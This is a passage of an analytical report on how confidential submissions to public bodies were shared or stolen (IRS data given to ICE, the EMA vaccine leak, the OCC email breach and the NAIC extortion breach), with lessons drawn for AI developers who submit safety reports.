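In February 2026 the IRS's chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo, admitted that some of ICE's requests had lacked a usable address. She estimated that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of the addresses sent, or at most about 2,400 people. Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", in a passage quoted by The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. Her figure is far higher because she counted every address that the IRS had disclosed without checking that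 ICE had supplied one, while Romo counted only the requests with a defective address. Her count fits the law, which makes the address a condition of disclosure.

On appeal, the government argued that the challengers had no right to sue and that there was no sharing policy for a court to review. But Judge Patricia Millett, who had sat on the *Centro* panel, told the government's lawyer that Romo's statement was itself evidence of the policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

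On 8 September 2026 the appeals court unanimously upheld the block. It held that the IRS's procedure for processing the requests "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported. The procedure did not require ICE to supply an address or limit disclosure to people working on the investigations. When the government complained that the order would hinder law enforcement, the judges called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The two appeals rulings are consistent. The IRS may give ICE an address in response to a proper request, but most of ICE's 1.28 million requests had not been checked to see whether they were proper.

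In a separate Massachusetts case, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026), a judge barred ICE and the Department of Homeland Security from viewing, copying or using the addresses that ICE already has. The Justice Department argues that the order is legally wrong and is hampering criminal investigations, according to *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE* (Sikes, 2026). At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it seek almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They had not ruled by early December.

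Critics also argue that sharing tax data discourages people from filing. The IRS once took this view, telling Congress that each exception weakens the promise of confidentiality on which voluntary filing depends. The Center for Taxpayer Rights told the court that interest in its free services had fallen significantly, including among immigrants, and Kollar-Kotelly accepted this as evidence of harm. This evidence is better than the general reasoning about trust that courts often rely on, but it comes from one organisation with a stake in the case, and people who stop visiting a tax clinic may still file their returns.

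### Breaking the rules and changing them

The criminal law protecting tax records is about as strong as any American confidentiality law, but it prevented neither disclosure. Littlejohn knew that he was committing a crime. The officials who sent the addresses to ICE had a signed agreement and legal approval, and the main criminal provision punishes *wilful* disclosure, so it does little to deter an official who has been told that a transfer is lawful.

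In its September ruling, the appeals court warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about the defects in the 2025 transfer, and that officials face severe civil and criminal penalties for wilful violations. Anyone who repeats the transfer in the same way will therefore find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

Until the courts stepped in, the main protection against onward sharing was the judgement of a few IRS officials. They refused ICE twice, and their refusals held until officials at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, sent the next request to someone else. People who submit information to an agency cannot easily guard against onward sharing. They can ask how well the agency protects its computers, but they cannot know who will be running it in five years or how those people will interpret the exceptions to its confidentiality rules. The same applies to a company that sends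 an AI safety report to a public body.

Sharing records between agencies also has some advantages over a press leak for the people affected. The transfer to ICE left a paper trail, which allowed the challengers to show what each agency had asked for and who had approved it. A court blocked further transfers within four months, whereas prosecutors took three years from the first articles to charge Littlejohn. A judge can also order an agency to stop using records, but cannot undo their disclosure to newspaper readers. However, the order against ICE came six months after the addresses arrived, and it works only if the agency complies.

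The harm from a disclosure also depends on who receives the records. Littlejohn exposed far more taxpayers, but most were businesses, and ProPublica wrote about only a small fraction of those exposed. ICE received fewer records, but it wanted them in order to find the people they described. Giving ICE the address of someone with a deportation order may harm that person more than giving a newspaper their full tax return.

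The challengers say the IRS has also hired a contractor to build a single database that would give its employees access to all taxpayer information. The government denies having any general policy of wider data sharing. If the IRS builds such a database, it will be able to answer bulk requests from other agencies more easily, and an insider may be able to take more than Littlejohn did.

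## Vaccine dossiers stolen from the European Medicines Agency, 2020

On 9 December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the Amsterdam-based body that evaluates medicines for the European Union, disclosed a cyberattack. The intruders had taken documents about the first COVID-19 vaccines, including evidence that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted in confidence, and some of that evidence appeared online within weeks. EMA lost technical evidence about a new product whose safety it was still judging, whereas OPM and the IRS lost records about people and businesses. This makes the EMA theft the closest precedent for the loss of an AI safety report.

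### What a vaccine application contains

A company that wants to sell a new vaccine across the EU applies to EMA for a marketing authorisation. It has to show that the vaccine works, that the benefits outweigh the risks and that it can make every batch to the same standard. The application contains the results of laboratory, animal and human studies, and a detailed account of how the company makes and tests the vaccine. Competitors would probably learn most from the manufacturing section.

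During the pandemic, EMA accepted data in instalments before applications were complete, a process it calls a rolling review. It also held discussions with companies that had not yet applied. By November 2020 it had files on both the Pfizer-BioNTech and the Moderna vaccines. The intruders also took some of the emails and reports that EMA staff had written about what they had read.

### From the first notice to the leak

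EMA's first notice gave little detail, and Mezher (2020), in *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed*, called it "scant". Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* (2020) gave more, reporting that the intruders had accessed documents about its submission on an EMA server but had not breached any Pfizer or BioNTech system. Five days later, EMA told Moderna that the intruders had also seen documents from its early discussions with the agency. Moderna's *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020) reported no sign of a break-in at the company itself. Neither company knew of any trial participant identified through the theft.

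In its December updates, EMA reported that it had hired an outside security firm. It later said that the breach was limited to one IT application, which it did not name. On 12 January 2021, EMA confirmed that some of the companies' documents had appeared online.

The stolen documents had probably been online for about two weeks when EMA reported the leak on 12 January. According to SecurityWeek's *EU Regulator*, the Italian security firm Yarix found a 33-megabyte file on an underground forum and dated the first posting to 30 December. *The European Medicines Agency’s COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) gives 13 January as the date the documents surfaced on two hacker forums, but that cannot have been their first appearance, since EMA had already reported the leak. The collection ran to almost 900 pages and included emails among EMA's top managers, confidential reports by its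 scientists and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics.

EMA's *Annual Report 2021* adds that some of the documents contained personal data, and that the agency notified the EU's data protection supervisor and the organisations concerned. The attack did not delay its vaccine reviews. EMA recovered all its costs from a cybersecurity insurance policy it had held since 2019.

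### Who broke in

EMA's annual report does not name a culprit or explain how the intruders got in. The more specific accounts all come from the press, mostly citing anonymous sources.

The earliest report was DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (December 2020). It said that the agency discovered the intrusion when it noticed a staff member logging in at unusual times. The intruders were using that person's account and had somehow got past its two-step login. A source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that a foreign government was probably responsible.

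In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, citing sources close to the investigation, blamed the breach on a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, according to Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). Republic World's *Hackers from Russia, China targeted European Medicines Agency last year* (2021) gives more of the newspaper's account. The Chinese group reportedly got in through a German university's systems in the first half of 2020. The Russians reportedly came later, exploited flaws in the two-step login and stayed for more than a month. They mainly wanted to know which countries would use the Pfizer vaccine and how much they would buy. Engadget noted that the EMA would not comment on who was involved and that both countries have denied hacking in the past.

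*Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence research centre CCDCOE, adds that the intruders sent some EMA employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues and carried malware. The page is unfinished and relies on *De Volkskrant* for this detail. It also wrongly places EMA's warning to Pfizer after the leak.

If the press accounts are right, EMA had the second login check that OPM lacked in 2014, and the intruders still got in. The check still has some value, but an agency that holds files of interest to foreign intelligence services needs other defences in case it fails.

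The reported interest in vaccine orders also doesn't explain the leak, because a government that wanted to know who was buying the vaccine had no need to publish anything. Whoever published the papers titled them "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!" Jean-Michel Doan, an analyst at the French security firm Sekoia, told Patnaik and Hordijk that Russian agents had stolen and then leaked data in this way before. This suggests Russian involvement, but another group could have copied the method.

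The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) cited the EMA theft as a recent example of attacks on EU bodies and counted at least 22 bodies that had suffered significant incidents in two years. Only 38 of the 65 bodies the auditors surveyed had an IT security strategy or plan approved by senior management. The auditors concluded that the bodies were not as well prepared as the threats required and called for binding rules. The EU adopted such rules in 2023, but intruders breached European Commission cloud systems in 2026.

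### What the leakers changed

On 15 January 2021 an EMA spokesperson told Patnaik and Hordijk that the agency would not verify the documents because they were stolen. Later that day EMA announced that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed* pointed out that EMA did not explain what they had changed.

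Ten days later EMA narrowed its claim, saying that the individual emails were authentic but that the perpetrators had selected and combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. EMA's annual report repeats this description almost word for word. Neither account identifies an email whose text the perpetrators had rewritten.

This is milder than the word "manipulated" suggests, and secondhand accounts have tended to omit the distinction. CCDCOE, for example, refers only to "altered documents". Selection can still mislead badly. Someone who reads several worried emails from the middle of a review, without the later replies, will get a false idea of how the review ended, even if every email is genuine.

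### What the genuine papers showed

The most important technical papers concerned the quality of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a viral protein. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. A broken strand may produce a shortened protein or none, so manufacturers measure "RNA integrity", the percentage of mRNA that is intact.

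The medical journal *BMJ* reviewed the leaked documents in *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021). In an email of 23 November 2020, a senior EMA official wrote that RNA integrity had fallen from about 78 per cent in the clinical trial batches to 55 per cent in the batches Pfizer proposed to sell. The cause was unknown, as was the effect on safety and efficacy. EMA raised two "major objections", the formal term for problems that a company must resolve before the agency will recommend approval.

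Patnaik and Hordijk took slightly different figures from the leak, but these show the same problem. Trial batches ranged from 69 to 81 per cent, while early commercial ones averaged 59 per cent, with some as low as 51.

By 25 November, according to another leaked email, the latest batches were back at around 70 to 75 per cent, which left EMA's staff "cautiously optimistic". EMA recommended the vaccine on 21 December.

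Accounts differ on whether the leak shows that Pfizer had solved the problem. Patnaik and Hordijk say it does, and that Pfizer had offered to adjust its manufacturing. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money found no sign in the papers of whether EMA had its answers before approval, according to NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021). The more cautious reading is preferable because the papers date from November, and a promising batch result that month could not show how the review ended. Health Canada, which was reviewing the same vaccine, gave better evidence when it later told the *BMJ* that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process, and that integrity was again in line with the trial batches.

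EMA told the journal that the amount of broken mRNA in the early commercial batches was too low to be a safety risk, but did not comment on how it might affect efficacy. It said further information from the manufacturer had settled the issue. Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich, told Patnaik and Hordijk there was reason to expect little effect, because BioNTech's early trials had produced immune responses with one microgram of RNA and the approved dose contains 30. Pascolo co-founded CureVac, a rival mRNA company, but left it in 2006. Pfizer called the episode part of the normal review process, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod*.

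The leak also exposed a disagreement over how quickly EMA should review the vaccine. In emails from 19 November, EMA's deputy director, Noel Wathion, warned of "political fallout" if the EU approved the vaccine much later than Britain and the United States. An EMA official described a call with a European commissioner as "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant". Three days later an official told Commission staff that EMA was going as fast as it could but had to keep its scientific review robust. The Commission and EMA both denied any political interference. Although the emails are good evidence of pressure on EMA, they do little to show that it worked, since EMA recommended the vaccine weeks after Britain and the United States had approved it.

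### Why the leak was hard to answer

When a company sends a regulator a safety file, the regulator's staff write down their concerns about it. If leaked, those notes may damage the company more than the file itself, and they can damage the regulator too. The notes are not on the company's own servers, so the submission creates new sensitive material as well as a second copy of the file. If an AI developer sends a risk assessment to a public body, a leaked email in which an official calls one of its safeguards weak would embarrass the developer and might also show an attacker where to start.

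Competent reviewers raise doubts, so the EMA's questions about RNA integrity suggest that its scientists were doing their job. Out of context, those questions look like evidence that the agency approved a vaccine it did not trust.

EMA had few good ways to correct that impression. An agency can expose a forged sentence by producing the original email, but it can correct a misleading selection only by releasing what the leaker left out. That would have meant publishing more internal correspondence and possibly more of Pfizer's manufacturing data. EMA refused to provide proof of the manipulation, citing the police investigation. Follow the Money criticised the agency's press office as guarded and inconsistent.

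Confidentiality also weakened the scientific reply. The *BMJ* asked several regulators and manufacturers what level of RNA integrity they considered acceptable, and none would give a figure. Britain's medicines regulator called its limits "commercially confidential", while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested asking Pfizer, which also declined. Readers of the leak therefore knew that integrity had fallen to 55 per cent and that regulators were now satisfied, but they could not tell how far 55 per cent was below the acceptable level.

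The leak seems to have done little damage to public trust in the Netherlands, at least at first. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* ("EMA hack and leak not yet undermining Dutch trust in vaccines"), a Dutch Ministry of Health memo from late January 2021, found that conspiracy theorists and virus sceptics had shared news of the hack widely, usually without the documents, but that few other people had paid attention. Willingness to be vaccinated was rising. According to the memo, however, it was too early to rule out an effect, because the thieves had published only some of what they took and might time a second release to coincide with the approval of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

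### The case for publishing from the start

Some experts thought the public should not have needed a leak to learn about the RNA problem. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug regulation at the University of Sydney, told Patnaik and Hordijk that such exchanges between regulators and companies "should not be secret". Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston, argued that openness matters most when the public is anxious and regulators are working unusually fast under political pressure. He wanted regulators to be open about the evidence companies submit and their own detailed assessments. Patnaik and Hordijk add that a public record of the exchange with Pfizer might have made some of the emails less damaging.

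EMA already publishes an assessment report on each medicine it approves, and it pointed to these reports when it responded to the leak. Its report on the Pfizer vaccine judged the quality "sufficiently consistent and acceptable", but according to the *BMJ* it remained unclear how the company had satisfied the agency's concerns. A fuller report could have described the drop in integrity, the objections and Pfizer's answer. The leaked emails would then have revealed much less, and EMA could have referred readers to an account it had written before the theft became a scandal.

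There are good reasons to keep some of the material confidential. Competitors could use the details of a manufacturing process, and officials who expect their emails to be published may stop writing down tentative concerns, which would make the review worse. Publishing each doubt as it arises could also cause needless alarm, because many turn out to have a harmless explanation. These objections apply less to publishing a finished account of the main problems and how the company solved them. The acceptable level of RNA integrity is harder to classify. Regulators treated it as a trade secret, but it reveals much less than the manufacturing method and would have helped outsiders judge the leaked figures.

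Open procedures do not guarantee that a regulator will disclose such a number. The FDA broadcasts its review meetings but refused to tell the *BMJ* what level it required. A fuller technical report would also have left out the emails about pressure from the Commission, which were embarrassing for reasons unrelated to Pfizer's trade secrets.

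## The bank regulator's email breach and the banks' response, 2023 to 2025

A breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, disrupted the regulator's work more than the earlier theft, which did not delay EMA's vaccine reviews. In April 2025, some of the largest American banks stopped sending the OCC files electronically after learning that an intruder had been able to read its staff's email for well over a year.

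### What the OCC collects from banks

The OCC is a bureau of the Treasury Department. It supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), and the banks among them held about two-thirds of all US bank assets. The OCC fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months and assesses its computer security each time.

Examiners need a great deal of information to do this, and banks are legally required to supply it. *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), a letter to the Treasury secretary from the securities industry group SIFMA and three other trade groups, lists some of the most sensitive items. They include acquisition plans, succession plans, earnings previews, specific flaws in security controls and the results of penetration tests, which are staged break-ins that a company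 commissions to find its own weaknesses. According to the letter, a bank receives about 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, and a quarter of those made during the examination repeat requests from other agencies. The trade groups want fewer examinations, so they have an interest in making the burden look heavy.

Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks also give the OCC the contents of National Security Letters, which are government demands for records in terrorism and espionage investigations. These letters can identify the people under investigation, so a leak at the OCC could warn a suspect even if the investigators had never sent the OCC anything.

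### Twenty-one months in the mailboxes

On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team told the OCC that a service account, which is used by software rather than a person, was interacting unusually with staff mailboxes. The account had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could open other people's email. The logins came through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. The OCC (2025) described these events in a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April but did not explain how the intruder gained control of the account.

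The OCC confirmed the intrusion on 12 February and disabled the account. It also reset every credential in its Microsoft system and hired the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike to investigate.

Press reporting revealed the scale of the breach. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) cited a draft letter to Congress and two people familiar with the matter. It reported that the breach affected about 103 mailboxes, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, and gave the hackers access to roughly 150,000 emails.

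Murphy and Bleiberg report that the intruder's access began in May 2023, while Finextra and Tech Monitor say June. Tech Monitor attributes its date to Bloomberg, which also published Murphy and Bleiberg's story, so the two dates probably come from different versions of the same reporting. May is more likely because it appears in the draft letter. A May start would mean the intruder had access for about 21 months.

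Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. The trade groups discussed the breach alongside attacks by foreign states, including a Chinese intrusion at the Treasury that came to light in December 2024. Murphy and Bleiberg's sources did not know whether the breach was connected to the Treasury intrusion.

Because the OCC had kept good records of its email traffic, it had established by mid-April 2025 which mailboxes, messages and attachments the intruder had accessed. OPM never established this for the first part of its own breach. But the logs did not help the OCC notice the intruder, and staff and contractors then had to read the stolen messages to find out what they contained.

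That reading took weeks, and the OCC's public statements changed during that time. On 26 February the OCC announced that the incident had affected "a limited number" of email accounts, with no sign of impact on the financial sector. On 7 April it decided the breach was a major incident, and it told Congress the next day. Like OPM, it met the seven-day deadline, but almost eight weeks had passed since it confirmed the intrusion.

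In its notice of 8 April, the OCC said the emails included "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of banks. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". His successor, Jonathan Gould, cited the breach in written testimony to Congress that December as a sign that the agency's support functions had declined over the previous four years.

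### Email as an unplanned archive

The OCC had two systems for receiving files from banks, a portal called BankNet and a service called Large File Transfer. Staff email also held so much confidential material that the intruder did not need access to either system.

An agency that designs an archive can decide who may open each file and when to delete it, but email builds up without those decisions. Each time an examiner forwards a bank's report to a colleague, the colleague's mailbox gets a copy, which may stay there long after the examination ends. An intruder who gets into the mailboxes can then read years of submissions and the examiners' comments on them.

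Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that she would have hoped the OCC would move some of this information to a more secure archive. She added that this is "extremely difficult" to do completely because people communicate so much by email. That is a fair defence of individual examiners but a weaker one of the agency, which could have required banks and staff to keep the most sensitive files out of email.

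The OCC's security assessments did not alert banks to the breach. In the fiscal year 2024 audit required by FISMA, the Treasury's inspector general rated the agency's security at Level 4, the second highest of five levels. In March 2024 an outside firm found no sign of advanced intruders on the agency's own network. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025) cited both results in July 2025 as evidence of the agency's strong security. The outside firm may well have been right about the network it checked, but the intruder was then reading the OCC's email in Microsoft's cloud.

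OPM's auditors had warned for years that its security was weak, whereas the OCC's email was breached despite good audit ratings. Companies therefore cannot rely on a favourable audit as proof that an agency will keep their files safe. The inspector general again rated the OCC Level 4 for fiscal year 2025, and appears not to have published a separate review of the breach.

### The banks stop sending files

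In mid-April 2025, Robertson and colleagues reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Banking Dive, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Bank of America had done the same, while The Paypers said the bank was rerouting information through channels it considered more secure. These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and the banks declined to comment or did not respond. But the trade groups confirmed in their June letter that financial institutions had disconnected from the OCC and paused transfers of sensitive information.

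Citigroup kept sharing information with the OCC as before. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that it was under a consent order, a formal agreement that put it under tighter OCC supervision than its rivals. A source gave Banking Dive a different explanation, that Citigroup had not usually sent such information by email. If the consent order was the reason, banks may be less willing to resist a regulator when they have more to fear from it.

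Some banks did not understand the extent of the breach until Bloomberg reported it in April. By then the OCC had given banks the names of some employees whose accounts the intruder had accessed, but had not told them what kinds of data were missing or whether the data included details of the banks' own security weaknesses. Marc Bleicher of the security firm Surefire Cyber told Robertson and colleagues that criminals could use the material for targeted attacks or extortion.

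The trade groups contrasted this with the OCC's requirement that banks report a serious computer incident to their regulator within 36 hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 36 hours begin only when a bank has determined that an incident is serious enough to report. Even so, a bank could have changed passwords or fixed a known flaw in February if the OCC had warned it that the intruder might have read about them.

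OCC staff also responded inconsistently. According to the trade groups, some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating the breach, even after many firms had disconnected.

### Whether a supervised bank may do this

Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that he did not think the banks' position was "crazy", since they have legal and contractual obligations to keep other parties' information confidential.

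The trade groups based their argument on the regulators' own rules. Bank regulators expect banks to assess and control risks from outside parties, and a bank that discovered a hack at a supplier would normally cut the connection until the supplier proved it was safe. The trade groups called the regulatory agencies "a critical third party" and argued that banks should treat them the same way. The OCC had supplied independent assurances for some of its systems, but the groups warned that banks could violate their own risk policies if they were forced to reconnect before they were satisfied.

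David Weber, a former special counsel for enforcement at the OCC, sympathised with the banks' security concerns but saw their pause as a serious threat to supervision. He told Robertson and colleagues that it was a "historic" act of defiance and signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

The OCC is less like a supplier than the trade groups suggest. A bank can choose and replace its suppliers, but examinations are useful because the bank cannot choose its examiner or decide what the examiner sees. A bank's internal policy also cannot override the OCC's legal power to examine it. Otherwise, a bank with something to hide could use any security problem at the OCC to justify delay.

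But Weber's description seems too strong, since the banks are known only to have stopped using certain electronic channels. The OCC said its on-site examiners could still see the information they needed, and nobody has shown that a bank refused to let them. Pausing an unsafe channel while offering another way to see the same records is a reasonable precaution that leaves the regulator's authority mostly intact.

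The trade groups went further in their letter and proposed that regulators suspend their requests for information whenever a breach occurs. This would be dangerous because a bank can fail in days, and the OCC took almost eight weeks to decide how serious its breach was. A regulator that could not request information during that time might miss a failing bank.

### What the regulators changed

The OCC tightened its Microsoft settings to match a federal security standard and increased its oversight of the contractor that ran its email. Brandt reported in *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security* that the head of technology and security would sit on the agency's executive committee from June 2025. By mid-2026 the OCC was using three outside security firms and had begun to align its own controls with the programme its examiners use to assess banks.

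Banks were still reconnecting in June 2025. JPMorgan, BNY and Bank of America do not seem to have announced when they resumed electronic sharing or whether they went back to their old practice.

The OCC had asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike to check BankNet and Large File Transfer after the email breach. On 25 February 2026, a security researcher acting in good faith reported a flaw in both and in seven related systems. The OCC fixed it the next day and temporarily suspended access (OCC, 2026). After reviewing months of activity logs, it concluded that only the researcher had gained access and that no data had been taken. The flaw may have been introduced after the 2025 checks, but it showed that moving files from email to a dedicated portal would not by itself make them safe.

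In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators proposed instead to hold less of the banks' highly sensitive material. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly* (2026) invited banks to identify such material, including network diagrams and detailed penetration test results. The agencies will then consider reading it at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) linked the announcement to the OCC breach and reported that the American Bankers Association was "encouraged" by it.

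The agencies conceded less than some banks may have thought. They promised only to consider alternatives to taking copies of banks' data, although the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* praised them for "making clear" that banks can keep control of such data in their own systems. Examiners may still take a copy for the official record if their superiors approve, and the agencies stated that the new approach gives banks no enforceable rights.

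The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone may have compromised their information. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information During Bank* (2026), the accompanying press release, describes this as 72 hours "after discovery". Under the statement itself, the 72 hours start only once the agency both has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC was still working out which banks to notify two months after it found the intruder, so the new promise might not have led to an earlier warning.

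When examiners read files at the bank, the regulator no longer holds the pooled copy that made the OCC's mailboxes valuable to attackers. The originals can still be stolen from the bank, and the bank has more control over what the examiner sees. In SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a group of trade associations argued that even regulators' portals and encrypted email "should be reconsidered" for sending sensitive files. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* summarised their advice to banks, which includes offering summaries instead of detailed records and excerpts instead of complete documents. Leaving out an employee's home address is sensible, but an examiner who sees only the bank's summary of a penetration test has to trust the bank's judgement of which weaknesses matter.

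Judges often assume that a leak makes companies less willing to inform a regulator, and the OCC breach provides some direct evidence of this. The evidence concerns a few very large banks, and the breach mainly affected how they shared information and how much of it the OCC kept. The banks pulled back even though they had a legal duty to cooperate and OCC examiners worked in their offices. A company that reports voluntarily has neither constraint and could stop reporting, and an AI developer might withhold safety reports for fear of a leak.

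## Breaches through suppliers: the insurance regulators' association and Opexus

The banks that stopped sending files to the OCC knew which agency had lost their data, but many senders know less about where their data is held. An American insurer files reports for its state regulator, and copies end up in systems run by an association of regulators. Someone who complains to a federal agency about discrimination at work has probably never heard of the software company whose servers hold the complaint. The senders chose neither the association nor the software company. In 2025, an employee whom the software company had just fired deleted dozens of its government databases, and in 2026 an extortion group broke into the association.

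### The NAIC's shared filing systems

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their chief regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a nonprofit whose systems connect all 50 state insurance departments and thousands of insurers, according to InsureReinsure's *The NAIC's PeopleSoft Breach* (2026). Poireault (2026) mistook it for a federal body in *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw*. The difference matters legally because FISMA's seven-day deadline for telling Congress about a major incident applies to federal agencies, not to an association of state officials.

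Insurers use one NAIC system to file their prices and policy forms, another to pay premium taxes and a third to apply for licences. *The NAIC Data Breach* (2026), by the law firm Mitchell Williams, lists several more, including one for examination working papers. The firm writes that together these systems are among the most concentrated stores of regulatory and proprietary data in financial services.

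### A way in through the accounting software

The NAIC uses PeopleSoft, business software made by Oracle, mainly for internal financial reporting. An extortion group called ShinyHunters exploited a "zero-day" in PeopleSoft, a flaw unknown to the software's maker and users. According to Google, the attacks ran from 27 May to 9 June 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *NAIC confirms PeopleSoft breach as cybercriminals target insurance regulators*). The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers who could reach the software over a network could exploit it without a password.

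Oracle published its first advisory on 10 June, two weeks after the attacks began. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) calls the release an emergency update. The NAIC detected the intrusion on 11 June and disclosed it on 17 June.

It is not entirely clear when the intruder got in. InsureReinsure dates the entry to about 11 June, which would mean Oracle had already warned its customers. But the association's own updates, in NAIC (2026), give 11 June as the day it discovered the access and describe the flaw as unknown at the time. The break-in therefore probably happened during the period Google identified, before Oracle offered its customers any protection.

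ShinyHunters doesn't seem to have singled out insurance regulators. According to Rosanes, more than 100 organisations received notices that their systems might be vulnerable, and 68 per cent of those were in higher education. An organisation can lose confidential submissions in a broad campaign like this even if the thieves had no prior interest in them.

While in PeopleSoft, the NAIC's accounting software, the intruder obtained credentials that opened some of the association's data storage. The flaw used in the break-in was unknown at the time and had no patch, but the NAIC did control what an intruder could reach from that software. It has not explained publicly why someone could get from there to data about insurers and their investments.

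### What ShinyHunters took

ShinyHunters threatened to publish the data unless the NAIC made contact by 22 June. The NAIC did not pay, and on 25 June the group posted what it said were 3.1 terabytes of stolen files, according to *3.1TB of NAIC data dumped on to the dark web* (Sellers, 2026).

The group had earlier claimed to have data from the main regulatory systems, including those for prices, taxes and licences. On the day it published the files, it called this an "overstatement" and blamed an analytical error and an AI tool's misreading of the data. Its revised claims still go further than the NAIC's account:

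| Material | ShinyHunters' revised claim | The NAIC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' filings | Financial statements and more than 264,000 filings in PDF form, dated 2017 to 2024 | Annual and quarterly financial statements that were already public |
| Credit ratings | About 45,000 files from rating agencies | Public and private ratings, without the analysis behind them |
| Customer records | About 2,000 orders, with names, email addresses and payment identifiers | No evidence that the intruder accessed personal or payment data |
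| Technical files | Cloud logs, configuration files and scripts containing stored credentials | Routine material such as outdated logs and configuration files |

Neither side is disinterested, since an extortion group earns more if its victim fears the worst, and the NAIC wants to reassure the insurers and rating agencies that supply its data. But little evidence now supports the most serious claim, about the regulatory systems. Outside experts hired by the NAIC found that the intruder had not compromised those systems, and Sellers reports that the group's revised list no longer includes them.

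The disagreement about personal data is still open. On 23 June the NAIC said that the intruder had accessed no personal information. Two days later, after the files appeared online, it said only that there was "no current evidence" of such access. It hired an outside consultant to compare the published files with its own analysis and expected the work to take at least several weeks. On 13 October it announced that it had finished updating its incident page, but the page still did not include any results from the comparison.

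The NAIC also told insurers that the intruder had taken nothing they had submitted in confidence. That may be right, but the stolen data did include confidential submissions from rating agencies. These agencies send the NAIC feeds of grades such as "BBB+", each attached to an identifier for a particular investment. Some of the ratings are private, and the NAIC itself says these "are considered confidential". The reports explaining the grades, which reveal much more than the grades themselves, were not in the stolen data.

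Sellers argues that the technical files are the real concern because even old ones can show an attacker how an organisation's systems are connected. This is plausible, since an organisation can change a stolen password in minutes but takes much longer to rearrange its network. Nobody has reported a later attack that used the files.

### Two months without new ratings

The breach did more visible damage to the NAIC's work than to the people and companies in the files. Some rating agencies stopped sending the NAIC their feeds soon after learning of the breach, much as the large banks had stopped sending files to the OCC.

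The NAIC uses the feeds to assign "designations", its own grades of investment risk. Insurers need designations for their financial reports and to show that they are within state limits on risky investments. The grades also affect risk-based capital, one of the measures regulators use to judge an insurer's financial condition. On 18 June the NAIC stopped assigning designations that depended on an outside agency's rating.

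All the feeds had resumed by 10 August, and the NAIC began publishing these designations again on 17 August. It also extended insurers' deadlines for filing private ratings by the length of the outage. Recamara (2026), in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*, reported that the breach had disrupted financial reporting across the industry.

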